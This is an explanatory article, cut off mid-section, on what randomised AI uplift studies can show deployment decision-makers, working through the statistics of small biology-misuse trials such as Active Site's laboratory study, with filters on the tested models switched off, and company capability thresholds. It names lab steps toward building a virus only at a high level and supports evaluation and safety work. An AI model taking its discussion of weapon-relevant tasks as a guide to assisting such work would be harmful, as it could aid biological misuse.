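# What AI uplift studies can and cannot tell those who decide on deployment

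## What uplift studies measure and which decisions they inform

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give the system to one group, withhold it from a similar group, set both the same task and compare the results. Most of these studies test large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in subjects including legal work, programming, customer service and biology. Studies of misuse bear most directly on deployment, because a developer has to judge a new model's safety before anyone outside has had the chance to misuse it.

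Biology is the hardest case. AI could lower the barriers to a biological attack, but as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains, it is hard to identify those barriers and harder still to know whether AI is reducing them. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions for the model to answer, tests the model alone, so it shows what the model can produce but not whether a person could use the answers.

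Uplift studies test how people perform when they use AI. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run such studies or were running one. Of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews, six dealt with biology, and seven, across various fields, looked at worst-case misuse. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Three of the studies will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons.

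### The word "uplift"

Uplift is the change in what people achieve on a task when they have an AI system, compared with a stated alternative. The change can be zero or negative, so Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer. They cite a trial by Becker and colleagues in which AI access did not make developers more productive.

Organisations also use the word "uplift" for different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for these trials, lists their uses. RAND, an American research institute, counts any increase in human performance that comes from AI access. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, ties uplift studies to bad actors and real-world harm. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a similar focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but does not define the method. OpenAI,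 the developer of ChatGPT, seldom uses the word, and has used it for one model version's improvement over another rather than for a gain in human performance. An older data analysis technique, "uplift modelling", identifies the individuals most likely to respond to a treatment and is unrelated to AI safety. Readers who see "little uplift" in a company document therefore have to check who or what the company compared.

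### From recruitment to result

Nearly all the studies discussed in the interviews were randomised controlled trials, the design used to test drugs in medicine. A team testing whether a chatbot helps beginners with a laboratory procedure, for example, first fixes the task, the time allowed and the standard for success, and then recruits participants. A misuse study cannot recruit would-be attackers by advertising, so it has to use a proxy population, such as students, in their place. Most of the teams recruited whoever they could conveniently reach, through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. A careful team also checks how well each volunteer already uses AI. One interviewee expected little uplift in a person who had never used a chatbot, but possibly a good deal in the same person after six months of practice.

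A random draw decides who gets the AI system (the treatment group) and who does not (the control group). With enough people, the draw spreads talent, diligence and prior knowledge roughly evenly between the groups. If the groups' results differ by more than chance would readily produce, the AI system is the likely cause.

The control condition is the set of rules for what the comparison group may use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, describes the common arrangement as basic internet access without AI assistance. The ban on AI is hard to enforce. Search engines increasingly build AI into their results, so the control group may get some AI assistance by accident. Participants can also open a commercial chatbot at home, and a cash bonus for good performance gives them a reason to. Researchers interviewed by Paskov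 and colleagues suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to cheating without penalty and the team can exclude their data.

Participants in an uplift study know whether they are using a chatbot, whereas participants in a drug trial can be given a placebo without knowing it. Their expectations about AI therefore become part of the measured effect. Graders can still work without knowing which group produced which result.

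When analysts compare the groups, they usually count each person in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they ever used the chatbot. This gives the intent-to-treat effect, which is the effect of *offering* the system. The effect among those who actually used it is a separate quantity, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to report both. The effect of offering the system suits questions about wide deployment, where many people will ignore the tool. The effect among users may be more informative about misuse, since a determined attacker would presumably use any tool available.

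### One trial, several numbers

In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each group, 2 people complete the task without AI and 6 complete it with AI.

The risk ratio is the second success rate divided by the first, which here is 3. ("Risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome was usually an illness; here it means the rate of success.) The risk difference is the second rate minus the first, which here is 4 percentage points. "AI triples the success rate" and "AI helps 4 more people in 100 succeed" both describe the same data accurately, but they leave very different impressions, and a reader can't tell from either that 94 of the 100 people with AI failed.

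A reader needs the control group's success rate to convert between relative and absolute uplift. Tripling the success rate adds 40 percentage points if 20% of people succeed without AI, but only 0.2 points if one in 1,000 does.

Only eight people succeeded in the trial, so the result depends heavily on chance. If one more person had succeeded in the control group and one fewer in the AI group, the ratio would have been 1.7.

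A confidence interval is a range built by a method that covers the true effect in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For the invented trial, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of −1.4 to 9.4 points for the risk difference and about 0.6 to 14.5 for the risk ratio. People often misread the 95% as the probability that the true effect lies inside the particular range a study reports.

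A credible interval does contain the effect with a stated probability, given the data, a statistical model and some prior assumptions about how large the effect might be. The same approach can also give the probability that AI raised the success rate. From the invented data, an analyst who starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely would put that probability at a little over 90%. An analyst who starts out more sceptical will get a lower figure, so analysts need to state their assumptions.

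The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the AI system made no difference. Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.28 here. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05 (the *Principles and Guidelines* paper calls for 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects). This trial therefore has a null result, meaning that the difference between the groups is not statistically significant. The result is compatible with both no effect and a tripling.

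Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. If the true success rates were 2% and 6%, a trial with 100 people per group would have less than one chance in five of reaching significance on the same test. To reach the usual target of 80% power, the team would need more than 400 people per group.

### What the participants do

Two trials can share this basic design and still measure quite different things. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that model cards, the documents developers publish about their models, often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise.

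In the simplest kind of study, participants answer a set of questions with or without the AI system. The answers are quick to mark, so the study can include many participants. But a participant who copies a correct answer from the system scores as well as one who understands it, so the result may reflect the system's accuracy more than any ability the participant has gained.

Other studies ask participants to plan a whole project, and experts grade the plans. This is closer to a real project, because participants have to put steps in order and notice what is missing. But the results depend more on the graders' judgement, and a sound plan does not show that its author could carry it out.

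The third kind has participants do physical work, for example at a laboratory bench, as in a trial that Active Site ran in 2025. Participants can fail at this work for reasons that don't arise in written tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) identifies the interaction between AI, humans and equipment as a likely point of failure in real uplift, which is a good reason to study it directly. The paper also states that such work is expensive and slow, that a truly representative group of participants is "probably impossible" to recruit, and that the cost alone strictly limits how far anyone can rely on physical trials to keep an assessment of AI risk up to date.

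### The decisions that follow

The most visible decision is whether to release a model at all. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of senior staff recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and state laws in California and New York provide for public reporting of safety tests. Neither the framework nor these laws specifically require an uplift trial, but a trial is one of the few sources of evidence about what people can do with the model.

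Deployment decisions are often about which safeguards to require. For models that could help people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists automated filters that block dangerous exchanges, continual testing for ways around them, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security controls.

Filters also hinder legitimate scientists, and Anthropic exempts some trusted users from them. An average over all study participants is of limited help in deciding whom to exempt. A developer would want separate figures for how much the system helps novices and trained biologists, because the two may be far apart.

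Publishing a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it works, is the hardest deployment decision to correct. A company that runs a model on its own servers can later tighten the filters or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and try to remove the safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies. Underestimating uplift therefore does more lasting damage when the weights are published than when the company can reverse the release.

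### Capability thresholds

Companies try to settle some of these questions in advance by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the idea behind the company's original policy as "if-then" commitments of this kind. The current text, in force since July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry and cannot promise to do alone.

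Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI has two general levels. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High means that a model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical means that it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at the High level, and already during development at the Critical level. For biology and chemistry the four thresholds look like this:

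| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What it makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, and using, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Developing novel weapons without the world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit | The best AI models of 2023 |
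| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the work with no human involved | None stated |

These definitions may change. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company was still using the Critical level in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the cybersecurity version to a model.

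An uplift trial does not directly test whether a model meets thresholds like these, partly because the baselines differ. OpenAI's High level is defined against the tools of 2021, while a control group in 2026 searches an internet full of AI-written answers. If those answers help the control group, the trial will find a smaller gap than the one the threshold describes.

The thresholds also don't specify how many people a model must help. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High level could require the model to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The invented trial, with its 4 extra successes per 100 people, would far exceed the first threshold but fall far short of the second. If the threshold is 0.01%, or one novice in 10,000, a trial with the typical 110 participants has almost no chance of detecting a model that has just reached it.

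## What a small or noisy estimate can and cannot rule out

A trial of ordinary size can be inconclusive even when success is more common than one in 10,000. In 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a biology laboratory. Its data were consistent with AI either halving or doubling the success rate. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, call it the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind, and they published enough figures for anyone to check what the result rules out.

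### The Active Site trial

The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. All of them took a four-hour course in using language models and were then randomly assigned to two groups. The 76 in the control group could use the internet, but Active Site blocked AI tools on the devices and network, including the AI summaries in search engines. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters, known as classifiers, switched off.

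Participants received goals but no instructions. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they had to find a method, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could repeat a task as often as they liked. The tasks used low-risk materials to represent the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The study also included a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA.

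The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, achieved by four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI, and the result was far from significant (p = 0.76).

The study's main weakness is that only nine people succeeded. The comparison otherwise looks sound. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Only four people in the control group reported using AI tools, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis keeps them in their original groups as non-completers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, paid for part of the work and was consulted on the design, but Hong and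 colleagues state that the funders had no authority over it.

### What nine successes can exclude

In percentage points, the result is fairly informative. The difference between the groups was −1.4 points, with a 95% interval of −9.9 to 6.9. A result like this would have been very unlikely if AI access had raised the success rate by 15 points, so a decision-maker can set aside a rise that large for these people, tasks and models. They can't rule out a rise of 5 points, which is well inside the interval.

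The result rules out much less when expressed as a ratio. A doubling from 6.6% would add 6.6 points, which is just below the upper limit for the difference, and the interval for the ratio runs to 2.62. Multiplying 6.6% by 2.62 gives about 17%, a rise of nearly 11 points, which is above the upper limit for the difference. The two limits are compatible because the control group's true rate is also uncertain. Five successes in 76 fit any true rate from about 3% to 14%. If the true rate were 3.5%, a rise to 9.2% would be a 2.6-fold increase but would add fewer than 6 points. A summary that gives only one of the two intervals can therefore make the data seem more conclusive than they are.

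Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes than their trial found, and experts surveyed for a companion study also expected higher rates. Based on pilot simulations, the team assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, in which case about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. With a control rate of 6.6%, groups of this size have 80% power only if AI raises the success rate to about 20%, three times the control rate. With Fisher's exact test, which the team used, the AI group's rate has to be nearer 22%.

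Hong and colleagues did a similar calculation after the trial and put its power at about 36% for an odds ratio of 2, which means a doubling of the ratio of successes to failures. That corresponds to a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, so the trial would have missed an effect of that size nearly two times in three. Statisticians often distrust power calculations done after the fact because many people plug in the effect they observed, which only restates the p-value. Hong and colleagues avoided this by taking the control rate from the data and choosing the effect sizes separately.

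Suppose a new team wants to detect a rise from 5% to 10% with 80% power, on a one-sided test at the 5% level. The standard formula for the number of people per group is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 340

Here 1.645 is the cut-off for a one-sided 5% test, 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, and the middle bracket measures the chance variation in the two groups. Using Fisher's exact test raises the required size from 340 to about 380 people per group. Even the lower number means putting 680 people in a laboratory for weeks, more than four times Active Site's enrolment. Smaller effects quickly become impractical to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7.5% would take more than 1,100 people per group.

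### Planned and unplanned analyses

More people succeeded at single tasks, so the results for each task are less fragile, although they answer a less relevant question. Hong and colleagues give these figures:

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.06 |
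| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |

The team planned the tests for the last four tasks before it knew who had been in which group. It did not tighten the significance level to allow for running several tests, arguing that each task reflects a distinct skill. That is defensible, but if AI had no effect on any of these tasks, four independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time.

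Growing cells came closest to showing a statistically significant effect of AI. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, and the p-value fell to 0.025. This comparison is less reliable than one between the full groups, because random assignment no longer fully ensures that the people being compared are alike. Having AI may affect how well the work goes, and therefore who keeps attending.

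The tasks also affect one another. Participants chose what to attempt and when, but they could not start on the virus until they had succeeded with the cells. Some of the AI group's lead in the virus task may therefore come from its lead in growing cells. Hong and colleagues accept that they cannot cleanly separate the effect of AI on each task.

The team changed some details of its plan after registering the trial. It registered the trial before participants began work and a fuller statistical plan later, but still before unblinding, when analysts learn who was in which group. It replaced its original statistical test, which is unreliable when successes are few, with Fisher's exact test. It also cut the amount of virus that counted as a success to a fifth of the original target, because it could supply participants with only small quantities of one material. Analysts who don't know the groupings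 can't easily bias such changes towards either group, so the changes don't undermine the comparison between groups. They do affect the absolute success rates, because participants faced an easier target than the one first registered.

The pooled estimate came entirely after the fact. Because completions were so few, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. The model is hierarchical: it assumes that AI's effects on the different tasks are related without being identical, so that each task informs the estimates for the others. It also allows for some participants being more skilled than others. For a "typical" task of this kind it gives a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1. (The upper limit happens to match the one for the main outcome, but the two intervals describe different quantities.)

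For completion of the three core tasks, the same model estimates a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, even though fewer people completed them with AI than without it. The estimate is higher than the observed ratio of 0.79 because the model also uses data from the tasks on which the AI group did better. Active Site's public summary gives the uplift for the average novice as between 0.69 and 2.4 times, which matches this model's interval rather than the planned analysis.

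Hong and colleagues present the upper limit of about 2.6 for a typical task as a basis for policy discussions. In the model's favour, the team chose it by comparing how well several models predicted data left out of the fitting, and the rival models gave broadly similar pooled estimates. But it scored only slightly better than a version that shared no information between tasks (−309.0 against −310.8, where higher is better), so the data give little support for sharing. The "typical" task is also extrapolated from five tasks that one team picked. The estimate is reasonable evidence that AI helped somewhat, but weak evidence of how large the help could be.

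Partial progress points the same way. The registered plan included an intermediate milestone for each task. Of the last four tasks, the AI group reached the milestone more often in three and equally often in the virus task, but none of the differences was significant. In a planned comparison of speed, people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. The team then divided the four tasks into 22 steps in an exploratory analysis, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. (The summary by Active Site counts 16 of 17, which fits the number of steps in the core tasks alone.)

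A lead in 21 steps out of 22 is much weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A group that merely starts more tasks will therefore tend to lead at many steps. Hong and colleagues also fitted a model that uses only the furthest step each person reached. It gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The result still depended on the measure used, since in the virus task the AI group led on the step-by-step measure but not on the planned milestone, which was harder to meet.

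Progress could matter a great deal if people had longer than eight weeks, since someone who gets further may eventually finish. But getting further doesn't guarantee finishing, as the AI group led at every step of assembling DNA except the last.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether AI helped some types of people more than others, such as those with more biology experience, and found no such differences. But a trial this small had little chance of detecting any. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that testing for such differences takes about four times the sample needed for the main effect.

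### Showing that uplift is small

A null result cannot by itself show that uplift is negligible, because a small enough trial will nearly always produce one. To show that uplift is negligible, a team has to first set the smallest uplift that would change the decision, then test whether the data rule out an effect that large.

Medical statisticians use two versions of this test. A non-inferiority trial is designed to show that a new drug is not worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin. In a misuse study the concern is an increase, so the team has to show that AI access does not raise the success rate by more than the margin. An equivalence trial is designed to rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction. For either test, the analyst can compare a confidence interval with the margin. At the usual 5% level, this should be a 90% interval, which leaves 5% in each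 tail.

For the main outcome of the Active Site trial, the 90% interval runs from about −8 to 5.4 points. If the smallest effect that matters is ten extra completions per hundred novices, the trial rules it out at that confidence level. The trial narrowly fails to rule out five extra completions, and it also fails to rule out a doubling.

Anyone who picks a margin now, however, already knows which conclusion it will lead to. Active Site ran a superiority trial, the usual kind that looks for a benefit, so it did not need to set a margin beforehand. The *Principles and Guidelines* paper asks teams to set thresholds of practical significance before the analysis and to state in their abstract which kind of trial they ran. It also suggests considering equivalence tests when a team expects little or no effect. It leaves teams to choose the margin themselves, which is the hard part in the case of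 misuse.

Ruling out a small increase in success takes a very large number of participants. If 5% of people succeed with or without AI, a team needs about 235 people per group to have an 80% chance of excluding a rise of 5 percentage points. To exclude a rise of 1 percentage point, it needs nearly 5,900 per group, which is more than any laboratory trial will recruit. Measuring a more common outcome, such as success at a single step, gives a more precise ratio, but somebody then has to judge how success at that step relates to success at the whole task.

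Carelessness in running a trial can shrink the gap between the groups, for example if control participants secretly use chatbots or the AI group is poorly trained in using them. A smaller gap makes it harder to detect uplift in a superiority trial, but easier to conclude that the model is safe in a non-inferiority trial. A developer who claims to have excluded a given level of uplift therefore needs evidence that the trial could have detected it, such as usage logs and records of what the control group did.

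### Why significant results from small trials exaggerate

A small trial that reaches significance is likely to overstate the effect. With five successes in Active Site's control group, the AI group would have needed at least 13, a rate 2.6 times as high, to reach significance on the team's test. If AI had truly doubled the success rate, any significant result with that control group would have shown more than a doubling.

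*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) proposes that researchers calculate how bad this problem is likely to be, before and after they collect data. It defines the type M (magnitude) error, or exaggeration ratio, as the factor by which an estimate might overstate the true effect, and the type S (sign) error as the probability that an estimate points in the wrong direction. Researchers usually calculate both for statistically significant estimates, since people tend to believe those.

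Suppose the true success rates are 5% without AI and 10% with it, and a team repeats Active Site's design many times with the same one-sided test. About one trial in five would reach significance. The average estimated rise in those trials would be about 11 points instead of the true 5, an exaggeration ratio of a little over 2. A sign error can't happen here, because a one-sided test can only detect a rise. A rough calculation suggests that with a two-sided test and a true rise of only 1 point, about one significant result in five would show a fall.

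Gelman (2017), in *Yes, it makes sense to do design analysis*, compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder pays too much on average. He notes that it also affects randomised experiments. The University of Virginia Library's *Assessing Type S and Type M Errors* explains that researchers often get into this position by expecting too large an effect when they plan a study and then collecting noisy data. Active Site's planners had expected a much larger effect than they found. The *Principles and Guidelines* paper cites evidence that repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals.

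The 17-point lead in growing cells among regular attenders is an estimate to discount on these grounds. It came from one of several comparisons and stands out because it was statistically significant.

The calculation's weak point is that it needs a guess at the true effect from outside the trial. A team that guesses too high will conclude that its significant result is barely exaggerated. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, wrote that he would not typically use these tools himself, because he does not want to summarise evidence by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, given how forcefully the original paper recommends the calculations.

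Gelman's reservation suggests a simpler remedy for readers of uplift trials: looking at the interval from every trial, whether or not the result is significant. The exaggeration arises when people pay attention only to significant estimates, so this avoids most of it.

### A stricter test or no test at all

The two laboratory and methods papers that examine these problems in most depth reach opposite conclusions about significance testing. The *Principles and Guidelines* paper argues for a 0.005 significance level for new claims because early studies in a young field set precedents, researchers can analyse the same data in many ways, and deployment decisions depend on the results. It allows looser levels for direct replications and for very large registered trials.

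Under this rule, the sample needed to detect a rise from 5% to 10% on a one-sided test grows from about 340 people per group to about 640. If the team can't recruit more people, it will miss more real effects. In a trial of Active Site's size, the chance of detecting that rise falls from about one in five to about one in twenty. With five successes in the control group, the AI group would need 18 successes instead of 13 for the test to detect a rise.

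Using a stricter significance threshold to reduce false positives, at the risk of missing more real effects, makes sense when a company wants to claim that its product makes workers more productive, because the public needs protection from false claims. In a misuse study, a false positive may lead to unnecessary safeguards, but a missed effect may lead to a release without necessary ones. A decision-maker who reads "not significant at 0.005" as "no uplift" makes a release without necessary safeguards more likely.

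The paper instead recommends treating p-values as a continuum, with labels such as "suggestive" and "strong", and calls for effect sizes, confidence intervals and practical thresholds fixed in advance. These recommendations are much more useful for a release decision than the 0.005 level. The paper acknowledges that its framework has not yet been tried in practice.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that uplift studies should drop hypothesis testing altogether. This view grew out of a pilot that Ethan Romero-Severson and colleagues ran at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task with bacteria. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model, and five had the internet alone. Three people with AI and one without finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were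 four with AI and three without. A chemical check then confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without.

The risk ratio is 3, 1.3 or 1.5, depending on the count used. An expert also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the comparison even less clear. Ten people are too few for any statistical test to show much. Even if everyone with AI had succeeded and everyone without it had failed, the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test would have been 0.008, above the 0.005 level.

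The paper argues more generally that a formal test does not make sense, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. It recommends instead recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage and observing how people interact with the model.

Differences between people are a weak argument against randomized uplift studies, because random assignment is designed to deal with them and the confidence interval widens to reflect them. If the interval is too wide to be useful, the decision-maker needs to know that, and a purely descriptive study would not show it.

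The case for describing what participants and models did is stronger. The Los Alamos team noticed in early runs that ChatGPT gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. This led the team to suggest, as a possible safeguard, that models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found from the chat transcripts that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but that the models frequently gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. People with AI made their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. From these findings, a developer can learn which model improvement would be most likely to overturn the trial's null result, which they could not learn from the risk ratio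 of 0.79.

Descriptive results cannot set a limit on how much uplift there might be. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that nobody currently uses uplift studies for a "go/no-go" decision that needs a single unambiguous answer. That is hard to reconcile with capability thresholds, which exist to trigger specific safeguards once a model crosses them. A developer might decide that a model cannot reach a threshold because participants fail in ways the model can't help with, but the developer would still want to know how many of them fail.

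The paper suggests choosing a sample size by dividing one by the probability that an attacker would give up using the AI system after a recent failure. If that probability is 1%, the AI group should have at least 100 people, so that the study can detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one such case. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 people.

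Both sides of the dispute can use the pilot's advice to choose a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. If nobody in a control group of 76 succeeds, five successes among 77 people with AI are enough for significance at the 5% level, compared with 13 if five people in the control group succeed. But the task must also be achievable with AI, and in Active Site's trial hardly anyone in either group completed the core sequence.

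Another recommendation from the pilot is to split the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. This gives analysts more successes to count and shows observers where the model helps. The results still need careful interpretation, because small gains at each stage can multiply over a whole project. If a project has five independent stages and AI raises the chance of passing each from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all five rises from about 3% to 8%. That is an increase by a factor of about 2.5, but a trial that tested the stages separately would measure a factor of only 1.2.

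## How far a result carries beyond the study

Even a large and precise randomized trial estimates only the average effect, on one task, of giving particular people access to a particular AI system, compared with whatever the control group could use. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much it would help other people, who may attempt other tasks with other tools.

Methodologists distinguish three kinds of validity that affect how far a study's result applies to a deployment decision. Internal validity is the extent to which AI access caused the measured difference. Construct validity is the extent to which the study's system, task and control condition match the ones the decision is about. External validity is the extent to which the effect would appear among other people and in other settings.

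Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers, who described nine kinds of problem. The team then rated how specific each problem is to language models. Four are familiar from other trials and mostly have standard remedies: choosing a realistic task, recruiting the right people, documenting the study and interpreting the result later. Four more are also familiar, but the standard remedies work less well for them: choosing a control condition, uneven skill with AI, information passing between groups and participants' expectations. The only new problem is that the system under study can change during the trial without the researchers knowing. These ratings are the team's judgement. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, although companies run some of the trials that matter most for release decisions.

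Without random assignment, even a simple comparison is hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) describes a 72-hour contest in which 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the AI teams completed at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. But teams entered the contest as one type or the other, so some of the gap may come from other differences between teams that set up an AI agent and teams that don't. The best human-only team solved more challenges than the best AI team, but this also proves little, because there were eight times as many human-only teams. If the two types were equally good, the best team would still be human-only nearly nine times in ten.

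### When the control group gets help from AI

Contamination happens when people in the control group use AI. Suppose the success rate is p₀ without AI and p₁ with it, and a share c of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the AI group does. The control group's success rate is then (1 − c)p₀ + cp₁, so the measured difference is:

p₁ − [(1 − c)p₀ + cp₁] = (1 − c)(p₁ − p₀)

If a share c of the control group uses AI, the trial measures only 1 − c of the true effect. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 10% to 30% and a quarter of the control group uses it. The control group's rate becomes 15%, so the measured difference falls from 20 points to 15 and the risk ratio falls from 3 to 2. The team would need about twice as many participants to detect the smaller difference with the same power.

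The formula is approximate because people who cheat may not be typical. If they would gain the most from AI, the measured effect shrinks further. It also shrinks if a share u of the AI group never uses the system, and the factor becomes 1 − c − u.

An analyst who knows what share of each group used AI can divide the measured difference in outcomes by the difference between those shares to estimate the effect of using AI rather than of being offered it. This widens the confidence interval by the same factor, so a result that was compatible with zero stays compatible with zero. The correction also depends on an accurate count of who used AI. In Active Site's trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using it, and contamination on that scale would reduce the measured effect by only about 5%.

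One interviewee expected cheating to be a bigger problem in uplift studies than in drug trials, because patients in a control group usually can't get the drug elsewhere. To reduce cheating, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, paid most participants in their written tasks an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, which left them little to gain from it. The team also logged every use of a model on its own platform and had the control group search in a way that avoided Google's AI summaries, but it concedes that it cannot rule out AI use elsewhere. Hourly pay without a bonus may also give participants less reason to try hard.

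Whether AI in the control condition counts as contamination depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. A company that wants to know what a new model would add to the capable chatbots the public already has should give the control group those chatbots. If a threshold is set relative to the tools of 2021, the control group should have no AI. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies restrict the control group to basic internet search, while others provide human experts or other software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so a coding trial measures the assistant's effect relative to autocomplete.

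The study by Zhang and colleagues includes an example of how much the control condition can matter. For one long task, both groups received the published paper that contained the key method. The AI group scored 53% and the control group 58%, while the AI group did better on all the other sets of tasks. The team suspects that providing the paper removed the search for sources, where AI would have helped. That explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the team also mistakenly left out part of the instructions for this task, and the models sometimes refused to help with it.

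Participants can also share information without breaking any rule. In a shared laboratory or classroom, someone with AI may explain a technique to someone without it, which improves the control group's results and shrinks the measured effect. Sharing within the AI group increases the measured effect. If one participant finds a good way to prompt the model and the others copy it, they do better than they would have alone, and a lone attacker would not have that help. The groups may also compete for equipment. If the AI group is ready first and occupies the machines, the control group has to wait, which also increases the measured effect.

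Interviewees suggested scheduling the groups at different times or recruiting people from scattered places. Long, realistic studies are the most vulnerable to sharing and cheating, because participants have weeks to talk to each other and to find a chatbot. A short, tightly controlled study protects the comparison between groups but is less like a real project.

### Changes in what the AI group receives

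A developer can alter a hosted model at any time, whereas a drug stays the same during a trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that when the researcher's team began designing a cybersecurity study, the publicly available models could run code and install software tools. Later the same model refused far more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

If everyone in the AI group receives an update on the same day, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but the result reflects exposure to a changing system rather than the effect of either version. If participants use different versions at the same time, the trial no longer tests a single treatment. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through their study, when Anthropic released it. They found no significant effect on the results, but only 11% of participants used the new model, so their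 check could have missed a fairly large effect.

The developer could remedy this by guaranteeing a fixed version for the length of the study and labeling each version clearly. Outside researchers can't arrange this without the developer.

Participants' expectations can also change the effect of AI access. People with AI may persist longer because they expect to succeed. People without it may give up because they feel unlucky, or work harder to prove that they can manage. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can treat such behaviour either as an error or as part of realistic AI use. For a release decision, it makes sense to consider the two groups separately. Real users also know that they are using AI, so any extra persistence belongs in the estimate. The estimate should exclude the effect of disappointment in the control group, because people who had never been offered AI would not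 feel it.

### How well people use the system

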